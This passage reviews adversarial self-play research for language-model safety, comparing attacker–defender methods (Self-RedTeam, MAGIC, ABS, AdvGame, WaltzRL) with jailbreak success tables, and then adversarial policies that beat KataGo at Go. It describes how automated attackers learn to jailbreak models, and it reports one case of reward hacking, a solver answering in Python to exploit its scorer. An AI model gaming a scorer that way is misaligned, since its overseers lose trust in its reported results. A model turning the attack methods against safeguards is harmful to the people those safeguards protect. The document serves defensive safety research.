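Language models usually choose their answers at random, so the same prompt can draw different responses. Liu and colleagues' proof assumes the defender gives one response to each prompt. If the response is random, the same steps show only that the defender's average payoff on each prompt is at least 0. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) object that a defender can meet this average and still give unsafe answers. A defender that gives an unsafe answer half the time (−1) and a top-rated safe answer half the time (+1) averages 0.

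Such a defender can be part of an equilibrium. Suppose the defender in the original two-prompt game can also give an unsafe answer to the benign prompt, for a payoff of −1. For example, it could give dangerous advice in reply to an innocent medical question. If the defender refuses the harmful prompt and answers the benign one helpfully half the time and unsafely half the time, it averages 0 on both prompts. An attacker that always sends the harmful prompt therefore can't gain by switching to the benign one, and the defender can't gain by answering the benign prompt better because it never receives that prompt.

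The objection applies only to prompts that have a well-rated safe answer and that the attacker never sends in equilibrium. If the attacker sent the benign prompt even occasionally, the defender would do better by always giving the top-rated answer. On a harmful prompt where no answer earns more than 0, any chance of an unsafe answer would pull the average below 0, which the theorem rules out.

Wen and colleagues close the gap with a stricter kind of equilibrium, called subgame perfect. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the defender must give a best response to every prompt it could receive, including those the attacker never sends. Their theorem then follows in two steps:

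- A refusal earns at least 0 on any prompt, so the best available payoff on every prompt is at least 0.
- A defender that sometimes gave an answer with a lower payoff than the best one could raise its average by dropping that answer. Every answer it gives with positive probability must therefore earn the best available payoff, and so must be safe.

In the two-prompt game, the stricter condition also rules out always refusing, because helping is the only best response to the benign prompt. But it assumes much of what a developer wants to prove. A model that gives the answer the judge scores highest on every possible prompt will be safe by the judge's standards, whether or not it was trained against an attacker. The hard part is producing such a model when training covers only a tiny share of possible prompts, and Wen and colleagues accept that finding this equilibrium exactly is generally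 intractable for language models.

Self-RedTeam's actual zero-sum rewards avoid the problem of averages without needing the stricter condition. In the table with payoffs of 2, a perfect defender can guarantee itself 2 on every prompt, so any equilibrium defender must average at least 2 on every prompt. Because 2 is the highest payoff available, every answer the equilibrium defender gives must earn 2. Leaving aside the extra rewards for format and rewriting, an equilibrium of the game Liu and colleagues trained on would therefore carry a stronger guarantee than their theorem provides.

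### One set of weights for two opponents

La Malfa and colleagues also object to using the same weights for attacker and defender. They argue that the two roles interfere with each other and that, as a result, training settles into "self-consistency", where the model's attacks no longer seriously challenge its defenses.

Their argument uses gradients. A gradient is the direction of change in the weights that raises some quantity fastest. They define the defender's objective, J_D, as the average payoff r when the shared weights θ produce both the prompts and the answers. The attacker's objective, J_A, is the average of −r over the same prompts and answers. They then describe training as a step along the sum of the two gradients:

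∇J_D + ∇J_A

By these definitions, J_A is −J_D, so the two gradients sum to zero and the model would never change. La Malfa and colleagues also say that when the two gradients are aligned, improving the defender also improves the attacker's objective. But the gradients cannot be aligned, because a quantity and its negative always have opposite gradients.

The mistake is in how they split up the objective. Shared weights can raise J_D in two ways, by producing better answers or by producing weaker attacks. Self-RedTeam does not reward the model for weakening its own attacks. It uses the defender's reward to adjust how the model answers, and the attacker's reward to adjust how the model writes prompts. If y_A is the prompt, y_D is the answer and π is the probability that the model gives to a text, the two adjustments are

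g_D = E[r ∇log π(y_D | y_A)] and g_A = −E[r ∇log π(y_A)]

Training follows g_D + g_A, apart from some rescaling and a penalty for drifting from the original model. La Malfa and colleagues arrive at this expression starting from ∇J_D + ∇J_A, but that sum is zero, since ∇J_D is g_D − g_A and ∇J_A is g_A − g_D.

Under the correct expression, the two roles can interfere with each other but don't have to. Each role undoes some of the other's learning if g_D and g_A point in partly opposite directions, while sharing weights does little harm if the two gradients are unrelated. The model receives different instructions in each role, so a large network may be able to keep the two behaviours apart. Finding out how much they overlap would require measurements in a real model, because it can't be determined from the algebra alone.

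La Malfa and colleagues also point out that when an attack fails, the update makes the model less likely to write that prompt again, and they take this as a sign of self-consistency. But the same would happen to an attacker with its own weights, because reinforcement learning makes any action that fails less likely.

Some direct evidence suggests that the roles can affect each other. Liu and colleagues found that their Llama attacker refused to write 25% of the attacks it was asked for, and they suggest that the model's safety training "leaked" into the attacker through the shared weights. The Qwen attackers refused at most about 0.1% of the time. However, Wen and colleagues found that an untrained Llama model also refuses many requests to rewrite harmful prompts, so sharing weights may have preserved this behavior rather than created it.

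### Do separate weights work better?

La Malfa and colleagues propose Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), which freezes the original model and trains two small add-ons called LoRA adapters, one for the attacker and one for the defender. The adapters contain about 1% to 3% as many parameters as the model. Updates to one adapter cannot change the other.

This produced stronger attackers at the two smaller sizes. Using 100 harmful requests, La Malfa and colleagues tested each method's attackers against the original, untrained Qwen models:

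| Model size | Self-RedTeam attacker | ABS attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 18% | 35% |
| 7B | 9% | 24% |

They also ran a cross-play test, in which each method's attacker faced the other method's defender. ABS attackers succeeded against Self-RedTeam defenders 17% of the time at 3B and 18% at 7B, while Self-RedTeam attackers succeeded against ABS defenders 6% of the time at both sizes. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that Self-RedTeam's defender is "markedly more permissive". That does not follow, because the attackers differed as well as the defenders. Against the same untrained model, ABS attackers succeeded two to three times as often as Self-RedTeam attackers, which could account for the whole difference.

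A stronger attacker did not always train a stronger defender. The next table shows attack success rates on two of La Malfa and colleagues' safety tests:

| Model size | Test | Original model | Self-RedTeam | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | WildJailbreak | 94.9% | 88.5% | 72.1% |
| 3B | HarmBench | 24.1% | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| 7B | WildJailbreak | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| 7B | HarmBench | 23.4% | 15.6% | 15.6% |
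| 14B | WildJailbreak | 84.5% | 66.1% | 70.6% |
| 14B | HarmBench | 11.9% | 5.6% | 9.3% |

At 3B, ABS was safer than Self-RedTeam on all seven of the paper's measures of resistance to harmful prompts. At 14B, it was safer on only two of the seven, and on one test of undisguised harmful prompts it did slightly worse than the original model, with an attack success rate of 2.2% instead of 1.7%. (These figures are not comparable with those of Liu and colleagues, who measured 74% instead of 84.5% for the original 14B model on WildJailbreak.)

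The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of sharing weights between the roles. Self-RedTeam trains the entire model, while ABS trains only the adapters, and adapter training sometimes collapsed, producing nonsense such as long rows of exclamation marks. A fairer test would compare two separate adapters with one shared adapter as large as both combined.

MAGIC goes further and trains two separate models, updating one while the other stays fixed. Wen and colleagues first teach the attacker 20 rewriting strategies so it starts out competent. On WildJailbreak, they report an attack success rate of 20% for their 7B defender, compared with 44% for Self-RedTeam and 70% for the original model. Qwen3Guard, the judge in MAGIC's training, also scored this test, which may favour MAGIC. With GPT-4o as the judge and an automated attacker called PAIR, the rates were 25% for MAGIC and 32% for Self-RedTeam,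 a smaller gap.

In a further experiment by Wen and colleagues, continuing to train the attacker alongside the defender made the defender more useful but somewhat easier to attack. When they froze the attacker after its initial training and trained only the defender, attack success on WildJailbreak was 13%, lower than with the full method. But that defender answered only 81% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 95% for the full method.

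*Be Your Own Red Teamer* offers evidence for sharing weights between attacker and defender. Removing the unified model from its method raised attack success in all 24 combinations of four models and six attacks. For Qwen2.5-7B under GCG, an attack that searches for strings of text that break a model's safeguards, the rate rose from 1.7% to 5.8%. Separate weights can produce a better attacker, as they did for ABS at the smaller sizes, but the results conflict on whether they produce a safer defender. Other researchers have changed the payoffs instead of the weights. Paulus and colleagues' AdvGame, for example, is no longer a zero-sum game.

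## What if the adversary is rewarded for every kind of failure?

The adversary in a strictly zero-sum training game can win by making success impossible. The learner then gets the same low score whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from. Researchers training agents in simulated environments met this problem before it came up in language-model safety, and dealt with it by changing the adversary's payoff.

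### Unsolvable mazes

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, studied how a program could design practice environments for a learner. In their main experiment, the learner had to find a goal on a small grid while seeing only nearby squares. The designer placed the learner, the goal and up to 50 wall blocks.

If the designer's reward is the negative of the learner's, its best move is to wall off the goal. Placing the blocks at random avoids this, but it rarely produces anything like a maze. Dennis and colleagues' method, called PAIRED, adds another agent, the antagonist, which attempts the same mazes as the learner. The designer's reward is the learner's regret:

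regret = U(antagonist) − U(learner)

Here U is the reward an agent earns in a given maze, and regret is a different measure from the one in the first section. If the goal is walled off, both agents earn nothing, so the regret is zero. The designer is rewarded only for mazes where the antagonist outscores the learner. If quick solutions earn more, the antagonist scores highest on easy mazes, so the designer earns the most from the easiest maze that the learner still can't solve. As the learner improves, the designer has to build harder mazes.

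Dennis and colleagues give a small example with two policies and two environments. We can think of the environments as a solvable maze and a sealed one, and of the policies as staying put and searching:

| Policy | Payoff, solvable maze | Payoff, sealed maze | Regret, solvable maze | Regret, sealed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Search | 100 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

A learner that maximises its worst-case payoff stays put, because searching a sealed maze costs 1. A learner that minimises its worst-case regret searches, because its regret is then at most 1 instead of 100. (If it can randomise, it searches 100 times out of 101.)

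PAIRED's learners solved a hand-designed labyrinth in 40% of trials. Learners trained with the zero-sum designer solved it in 10%, and those trained on random grids never did. On a harder maze, PAIRED's learners succeeded in 18% of trials and the other two groups in none. Dennis and colleagues also trained a simulated hopping robot while an adversary applied forces to its joints. Once the zero-sum adversary reached full strength, it drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training.

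PAIRED removes the reward for impossible tasks but is still a zero-sum game. The designer and the antagonist are both rewarded for high regret, so the proof treats them as a single player against a learner rewarded for low regret. The minimax theorem then applies, with regret as the payoff. Using regret does not change the learner's incentives, because the learner cannot affect the antagonist's score.

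### When regret stops being useful

Regret can also lead the designer to keep setting tasks that teach nothing. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) calls this problem regret stagnation. Suppose a maze's goal is behind one of two identical doors, and opening the wrong door ends the attempt. The best policy for each maze opens the correct door, but the learner can't tell which maze it is in, so its regret on these mazes can never fall to zero. If that regret is higher than its regret on other mazes, the designer keeps building two-door mazes, and the learner stops improving on mazes where it still could.

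*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) adds that regret depends on the optimal policy, which is usually unknown. It describes an alternative score called learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the learner's success rate on a task. Learnability is zero if the learner always fails or always succeeds, and it peaks at 1/4 when the learner succeeds half the time.

A challenger rewarded for a moderate success rate can also maximize its reward without teaching the solver anything. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) considers a challenger whose reward is highest when the solver succeeds with some target probability. If the target is one half, the challenger could ask the solver to guess a coin toss, and the success rate would stay at one half whatever the solver learned. The paper therefore advises against running this kind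 of self-play long enough for the agents to exploit the rules fully, which developers can do in two-player zero-sum games.

### Gibberish as a successful attack

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained one language model as both a challenger, which wrote instructions, and a solver, which followed them. The challenger's reward was the negative of the solver's average score. Some runs degenerated into "adversarial nonsense". In the example they give, the solver exploited the model that scored its answers by responding to most requests in Python, even when this was clearly unhelpful.

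To fix this, Kuba and colleagues had the original model rate the quality of each exchange and added this rating to both players' rewards. This meant the game was no longer zero-sum, and they found that training could continue more or less indefinitely. But in their main experiment, which used a different scoring model, the change made little difference. The zero-sum version won 40.1% of comparisons with the original model, and the version with the quality rating won 40.6%.

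Paulus and colleagues expect a similar problem in safety training. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker rewrites harmful and benign requests, as in Self-RedTeam. The defender should comply with the benign ones and deflect the harmful ones, for example by offering safe information on a related topic. If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could succeed on either kind of request by getting the defender to produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good deflection.

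AdvGame instead swaps the two criteria. For a harmful request, the judge rewards the defender for deflecting and the attacker for getting the defender to comply. For a benign request, the defender's reward is for complying and the attacker's is for causing a deflection. The table shows the difference for a harmful request, with made-up scores based on the judge's instructions:

| Defender's answer | Defender's score | Attacker's score if inverted | Attacker's score if swapped |
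|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, informative deflection | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Plain refusal | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With inverted scores, the attacker gains as much from gibberish as from a harmful answer, so it may settle for whichever is easier to cause. It gains nothing from gibberish when the scores are swapped. The swapped game is general-sum, and both players have a reason to avoid gibberish, because any other answer in the table is better for at least one of them and worse for neither.

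The objection is weaker against Self-RedTeam, the zero-sum method that Paulus and colleagues use for comparison. Liu and colleagues reward its defender separately for harmless answers and for correct decisions to refuse or help. Suppose the judge labels gibberish as harmless and not a refusal, and each reward is worth 1. If the defender answers a harmful prompt with gibberish, both players get 0. If it gives a harmful answer, the attacker gets 2, so the attacker still earns more from a real jailbreak. The method is weaker on benign prompts, where a defender that answers with gibberish would earn the full 2.

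The case for swapping the rewards is also more about learning than about equilibrium. In Paulus and colleagues' equilibrium analysis, the best defender gives the best answer to each prompt separately, whatever the attacker's reward. The attacker's reward matters in practice because training covers only some prompts, and the attacker chooses which. It also matters because the real defender sees only the rewritten prompt and has to infer whether the original request was harmful.

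### How AdvGame trains the two models

AdvGame uses separate models for the attacker and the defender. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write harmful attacks will necessarily be unsafe as a defender. In the main version, AdvGame-DPO-MD, each training step works as follows:

1. The attacker writes two versions of a harmful or benign request.
2. A judge checks that each version keeps the intent of the original.
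3. The defender writes two answers to each version that passes.
4. The judge compares the two answers side by side and picks the better one.
5. The judge compares the attacker's two versions by the defender's better answer to each, using the swapped criterion. If only one version kept the original intent, that version wins.
6. Both models learn from these choices through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected one.

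Paulus and colleagues compare answers in pairs because language models are better at choosing between two answers than at scoring a single answer accurately. During training, a copy of each model that uses a moving average of its past parameters generates the prompts and answers, which makes learning steadier.

### Large gains, with exceptions

Paulus and colleagues tested AdvGame on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. DAN is a collection of jailbreak prompts people have used in practice, many of which ask the model to play a character without rules. The last row gives the share of benign prompts written to look like jailbreaks that the model answered. All figures are percentages.

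| Test | Qwen: original | Qwen: Self-RedTeam | Qwen: AdvGame | Llama: original | Llama: Self-RedTeam | Llama: AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| Attack success, DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| Benign prompts answered, WildJailbreak | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |

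AdvGame made Qwen much safer than Self-RedTeam did on all three attack collections. The automated attacker PAIR succeeded 37.2% of the time against the Self-RedTeam version of Qwen and 7.2% against the AdvGame version. On Arena-Hard, which tests general ability with difficult requests, Qwen's score rose from 55.5 to 61.3 with AdvGame and fell to 52.2 with Self-RedTeam.

The results for Llama are more mixed. After AdvGame training, Llama refused about 30% of the benign prompts that looked like jailbreaks, up from about 1%. Paulus and colleagues suggest that the Llama attacker was too weak to produce enough varied benign prompts, and point out that Self-RedTeam shows a similar gap between the two models. On DAN, Llama was less safe with AdvGame than with Self-RedTeam. Three other defences, tested on the closely related Llama-3-8B, had attack success rates of 1% or less on DAN, but they answered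 fewer of the benign prompts.

AdvGame did no better than Self-RedTeam against GCG on Qwen, where GCG succeeded 25.3% of the time against AdvGame and 23.4% against Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues aimed their defence at readable attacks, and the strings that GCG finds are often unreadable.

### Which change made the difference?

AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in its payoffs, its use of separate models, its judge and its learning method, so the overall comparison cannot show which change mattered. The variants that Paulus and colleagues trained on Qwen are more informative:

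| Version | HarmBench attack success | WildJailbreak attack success | DAN attack success | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 52.2 |
| AdvGame-GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% | 51.5 |
| AdvGame-DPO-MD | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
| DPO-MD with a fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 61.8 |
| DPO-MD with answers scored one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3 |
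| DPO-MD without the moving average | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6 |

AdvGame-GRPO is the AdvGame variant closest to Self-RedTeam. Like AdvGame-DPO-MD, it has swapped rewards and separate models, but its judge scores answers individually, and the models learn through GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that favours answers scoring above their group's average. On HarmBench, AdvGame-DPO-MD improves on Self-RedTeam by 12.1 points, and AdvGame-GRPO accounts for only 1.9 of them. The other 10.2 come from the pairwise judge and the training method. On WildJailbreak, AdvGame-GRPO accounts for more than half of the improvement. Even these gains may not be due to the payoffs, because AdvGame-GRPO also differs from Self-RedTeam in having separate models and a different judge model.

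Other variants also show how much the training method matters. Without the moving average, AdvGame did worse than Self-RedTeam on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, even though it kept the swapped rewards, separate models and pairwise judge. But the moving average doesn't always help. Adding it to AdvGame-GRPO raised attack success on HarmBench from 14.9% to 33.6%, slightly above the original model's rate.

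The fixed attacker learned to write in the required format but got no reward for breaking the defender's safeguards. With this attacker, attack success on HarmBench was 5.1%, compared with 4.7% when the attacker kept learning, so the swapped rewards contributed little on this test compared with giving the attacker no such reward. They mattered more on WildJailbreak, where attack success was about twice as high with the fixed attacker. Paulus and colleagues' argument implies that an inverted reward might have been worse than none. Their claim about gibberish is plausible, but they did not test it by training a version that inverted the attacker's reward and kept everything else the same.

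Zero-sum payoffs can also work well with separate models. In MAGIC, which beat Self-RedTeam on WildJailbreak, Wen and colleagues set the attacker's reward to the negative of the defender's, apart from a small reward for correct formatting. Training details also had large effects in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026). Attack success on WildJailbreak and DAN rose sharply when the researchers stopped normalising each part of the reward separately, or started with an untrained attacker. Neither change much affected the defender's usefulness.

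### Replacing the adversary with a partner

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, drop the adversary. Their method, WaltzRL, trains a conversation agent that answers the user and a feedback agent that reviews the answer. If the feedback agent judges an answer to be unsafe or an unnecessary refusal, it explains what to change, and the conversation agent tries again. Developers deploy both agents, so an attack has to get past both.

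The conversation agent earns 1 for an answer that is safe and doesn't refuse unnecessarily, and 0 otherwise. The main part of the feedback agent's reward is the improvement it brings about:

improvement = R(revised answer) − R(first answer)

where R is the conversation agent's reward. Useful advice earns 1, and advice that spoils a good answer costs 1. The feedback agent receives this reward only if it diagnosed the first answer correctly. The two agents' rewards are not identical, because the feedback agent can gain only when the first answer is bad. But its feedback comes too late to make that answer worse, so both agents benefit from a better revision.

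A partner can run out of useful practice, much as a learner can when its task is impossible. Late in training, most of the conversation agent's first answers were already good, so the feedback agent had few mistakes to learn from. Zhang and colleagues therefore first trained the feedback agent alone, with the conversation agent frozen, and then trained the two together.

They tested WaltzRL on Llama-3.1-8B and compared it with simpler systems. The safeguard in the table is a separate model that replaces any answer it considers unsafe with a refusal:

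| System | Average attack success | Average over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Original model with safeguard | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| One model trained alone | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| One model trained alone, with safeguard | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Two untrained models working together | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| WaltzRL | 3.7% | 7.6% |

Training one model alone achieved most of the reduction in over-refusal and more than half of the reduction in attack success. WaltzRL's clearest advantage was lowering attack success further without the extra refusals that a safeguard causes. The content of the feedback also mattered. Over-refusal was still 16.6% when Zhang and colleagues gave the untrained model a correct diagnosis of its first answer and a standard instruction to fix it, but no detailed advice. WaltzRL added little overhead in ordinary use, since the feedback agent stepped in on only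 6.7% of general requests.

WaltzRL's training prompts came from existing collections, so it has no attacker looking for new weaknesses. It did generalise to FORTRESS, a set of attacks from a different source, where attack success was 6.2%, compared with 22.8% for the model trained alone. But Zhang and colleagues tested it only on fixed sets of prompts, while Paulus and colleagues also ran attacks that adapted to the defender. An attacker that could revise its prompts after seeing the pair's answers would be a harder test.

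## Can opponents still exploit agents trained by zero-sum self-play?

The zero-sum model fits Go better than it fits language-model safety, because the players' interests are opposed and the rules are the same in training and in use. Self-play has also produced Go programs far stronger than any human, but researchers have trained opponents that beat one of the strongest in nearly every game, using a strategy that people can copy.

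### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo is a leading open-source Go program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses these suggestions to look ahead. The number of "visits" in a search is roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo is superhuman at 128 visits or more.

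Wang and colleagues trained an attacker by a method they call victim-play. The attacker played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. It started with random parameters and first faced an early, weaker version of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers gave it a stronger opponent, either by using a stronger version of KataGo or by letting KataGo search more. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

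The attack required what Wang and colleagues call gray-box access, meaning the attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program could have this access. During a game, the attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on. Wang and colleagues then added a rule to stop KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

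They trained a second attacker against the patched version, and it found a different weakness. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often recognises the danger only one move before the capture. This "cyclic" attack also worked on the original, unpatched KataGo:

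| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 97% |
| 1 million visits | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

More search helps, but it isn't a practical defence because ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The attacker plays Go poorly enough that human amateurs can beat it, but its strategy is simple enough for a person to learn. A Go expert on Wang's team studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked program on a public Go server. The expert even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. The expert also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000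 visits per move.

The weakness is therefore not specific to KataGo. Without further training, the attacker itself won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against a third program, ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should normally win none. Wang and colleagues also cite a separate team that trained an opponent against a copy of AlphaZero, the DeepMind system whose training method KataGo adapts. That opponent won 65% of games when AlphaZero used 800 visits.

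### Three defences, and new attackers against each

A defence that stops a known attack may fail against an attacker that trains on the defended program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences in this way:

- **Practice from cyclic positions.** KataGo's developer had already begun starting a small share of self-play games, at most a few tenths of a percent, from hand-written positions based on the attack.
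- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** Starting from an older KataGo network, Tseng and colleagues trained the program against the latest attacker, then trained a new attacker against the improved program, and repeated this nine times. In each round, the program played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself.
- **A different kind of network.** KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

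The first two defences worked well against the attackers used in training. After the nine rounds, the program lost only a few percent of games to earlier attackers when it had a moderate amount of search. New attackers did much better. The table includes one result, the 27% in the third row, from *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website that presents the attacks and example games:

| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
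|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic practice, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic practice, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic practice, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Cyclic practice, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, from a ninth round of attack | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
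| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, the program needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from capturing a stone in return. The other attacks in the table are variants of the original. People find the variants about equally easy to defend against, but a program that had learned to stop one often lost to the next.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker almost always lost when the nine-round program used 4,096 visits, whereas the original attacker had won 97% of games against an undefended KataGo with that much search. Across the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as improving the program. But an outsider doesn't have to repeat all nine rounds, and the separately trained attacker used less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the program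 it beat.

Tseng and colleagues' results also show that a low estimate of exploitability can be misleading. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight won relatively few games against the programs they trained on, which made those programs look robust. The ninth attacker then beat all of those programs, even when they used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

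### Where robustness stands in 2026

Some newer networks resist the original attack better. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. In a test based on 24 of the original attacker's games, the attack succeeded 24% of the time against this network, compared with 70% against a purely convolutional one. The result does not show how the mixed network would do against an attacker trained to beat it, since Tseng and colleagues' defences had also stopped old attackers.

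KataGo began switching its self-play to transformer networks in August 2026. The new networks are stronger and more efficient, but Tseng and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to expect transformers alone to remove the weakness. Nobody appears to have published results for an attacker trained against these new networks.

According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the former world number one Ke Jie said in August 2026 that people can still beat the best Go programs, even after giving them nine stones, by "playing dumb" with chaotic moves that gradually wear the program down. His claim matches the expert's earlier win, but he made it on a livestream and it is not a test result.

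A better-known human victory that summer is weaker evidence. In July, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, but he had a two-stone head start (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts this advantage at about 17 points and describes how Shin won the second game by simplifying the board early and protecting his lead. KataGo also had only 20 seconds per move, while Shin had five hours per game. With a two-stone head start, perfect play by Shin would probably beat any opponent, so the result doesn't show that KataGo is exploitable in an even game.

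### Why the minimax theorem still holds

The minimax theorem's guarantee applies only to equilibrium strategies, and KataGo does not play one. If two players take each colour equally often, Go is the same game for both, so an equilibrium strategy would win at least half its games on average against any opponent, counting a draw as half a win. At 4,096 visits, KataGo won about 3% of its games against an adversary. Its exploitability is therefore at least 0.47 wins per game, out of a possible 0.5.

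Training usually produces an approximate equilibrium. Martin and Sandholm define an ε-equilibrium as one in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. In the guarding game from the first section, a defender who guards A with probability 0.74 instead of the equilibrium 0.75 is still playing an approximate equilibrium strategy, with an exploitability of only 0.03.

In Go, however, a program can be wrong in very few positions and still be highly exploitable. A program might play perfectly except in one kind of position, which comes up in one self-play game in a million. Its average error over self-play games would be tiny, but if an opponent could steer every game into that kind of position, the program would lose every game. To limit exploitability, a program has to play well in every position an opponent could bring about, including those that never come up in self-play.

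Self-play may also rarely reach the positions a program misjudges. If KataGo misjudges a ring of stones as safe, the copy it plays against does too and rarely tries to surround the ring, so few games reveal the mistake. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the Go attacks, KataGo's developer argues that these cyclic groups are too rare in self-play for the network to learn to judge them. They also vary in many ways, such as the ring's size and whether the stones inside are safe, so learning to handle a few examples may not be enough.

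Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play, because a different network did not fix the problem. But self-play can't be the whole explanation. Ju and colleagues trained their 19-by-19 Go networks on a million human games, without self-play, and the convolutional one was still vulnerable. The rarity of large rings in the training games could explain both cases, if strong human players seldom build them either.

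The no-regret results from the first section do not rule out this failure. Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions, far too many for those results to apply, so KataGo has to generalise from the positions it has seen. Its users also normally run a single recent network, not an average over the whole of training.

KataGo's defeats show that correct payoffs are not enough to make an agent robust. Its developers gave it the right objective, and its attackers had exactly the opposite one, as the zero-sum model assumes. Treating Go as a general-sum game would have changed nothing, because the payoffs would still have added up to zero. These defeats therefore don't support the criticism that zero-sum training leaves out cooperation, threats and shared losses. Evidence for that criticism has to come from cases in which the players' interests partly agree, such as when an agent fails to work with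 unfamiliar partners.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

A game is transitive if players can be ranked so that the better one always tends to win. Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive because each action beats one of the others and loses to the other. The Go attacks form a similar cycle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. Wang and colleagues contrast this cycle with an argument by Czarnecki and others that games like Go become more transitive as players improve.

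Cycles make progress hard to measure because a single rating for each player cannot represent them. The ratings would have to place the attacker both above and below the amateurs. KataGo's developers calculate its ratings from games against a variety of its networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects. But because all the opponents are KataGo networks, the ratings don't measure a weakness that the networks share.

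Self-play can also go in circles when each strategy loses to the next in a cycle, as in the guarding game. Inverse quotes the creators of AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy video game StarCraft II, on an agent that moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the agent trains against a mixture of all its past strategies. If the mixture contains rock, paper and scissors in equal parts, no action does better than the others, so the agent has no reason to keep switching.

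Past versions of an agent may still share its blind spots. AlphaStar's developers therefore trained a "league" of agents with different jobs, as KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes:

- Main agents train against themselves and all past players in the league. They face the opponents that beat them most often more frequently.
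- Main exploiters train only against the main agents and look for their weaknesses.
- League exploiters train against all past players and look for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

All these agents regularly add frozen copies of themselves to the league. The developers can also reset an exploiter to an earlier agent trained on human games, so that it searches for weaknesses afresh. Google DeepMind (2019) compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing the player's flaws, without trying to beat every opponent themselves. Each match is still zero-sum, but the league changes whom the agents play. A main exploiter works much like the attacker in victim-play, except that the main agent can learn from losing to it.

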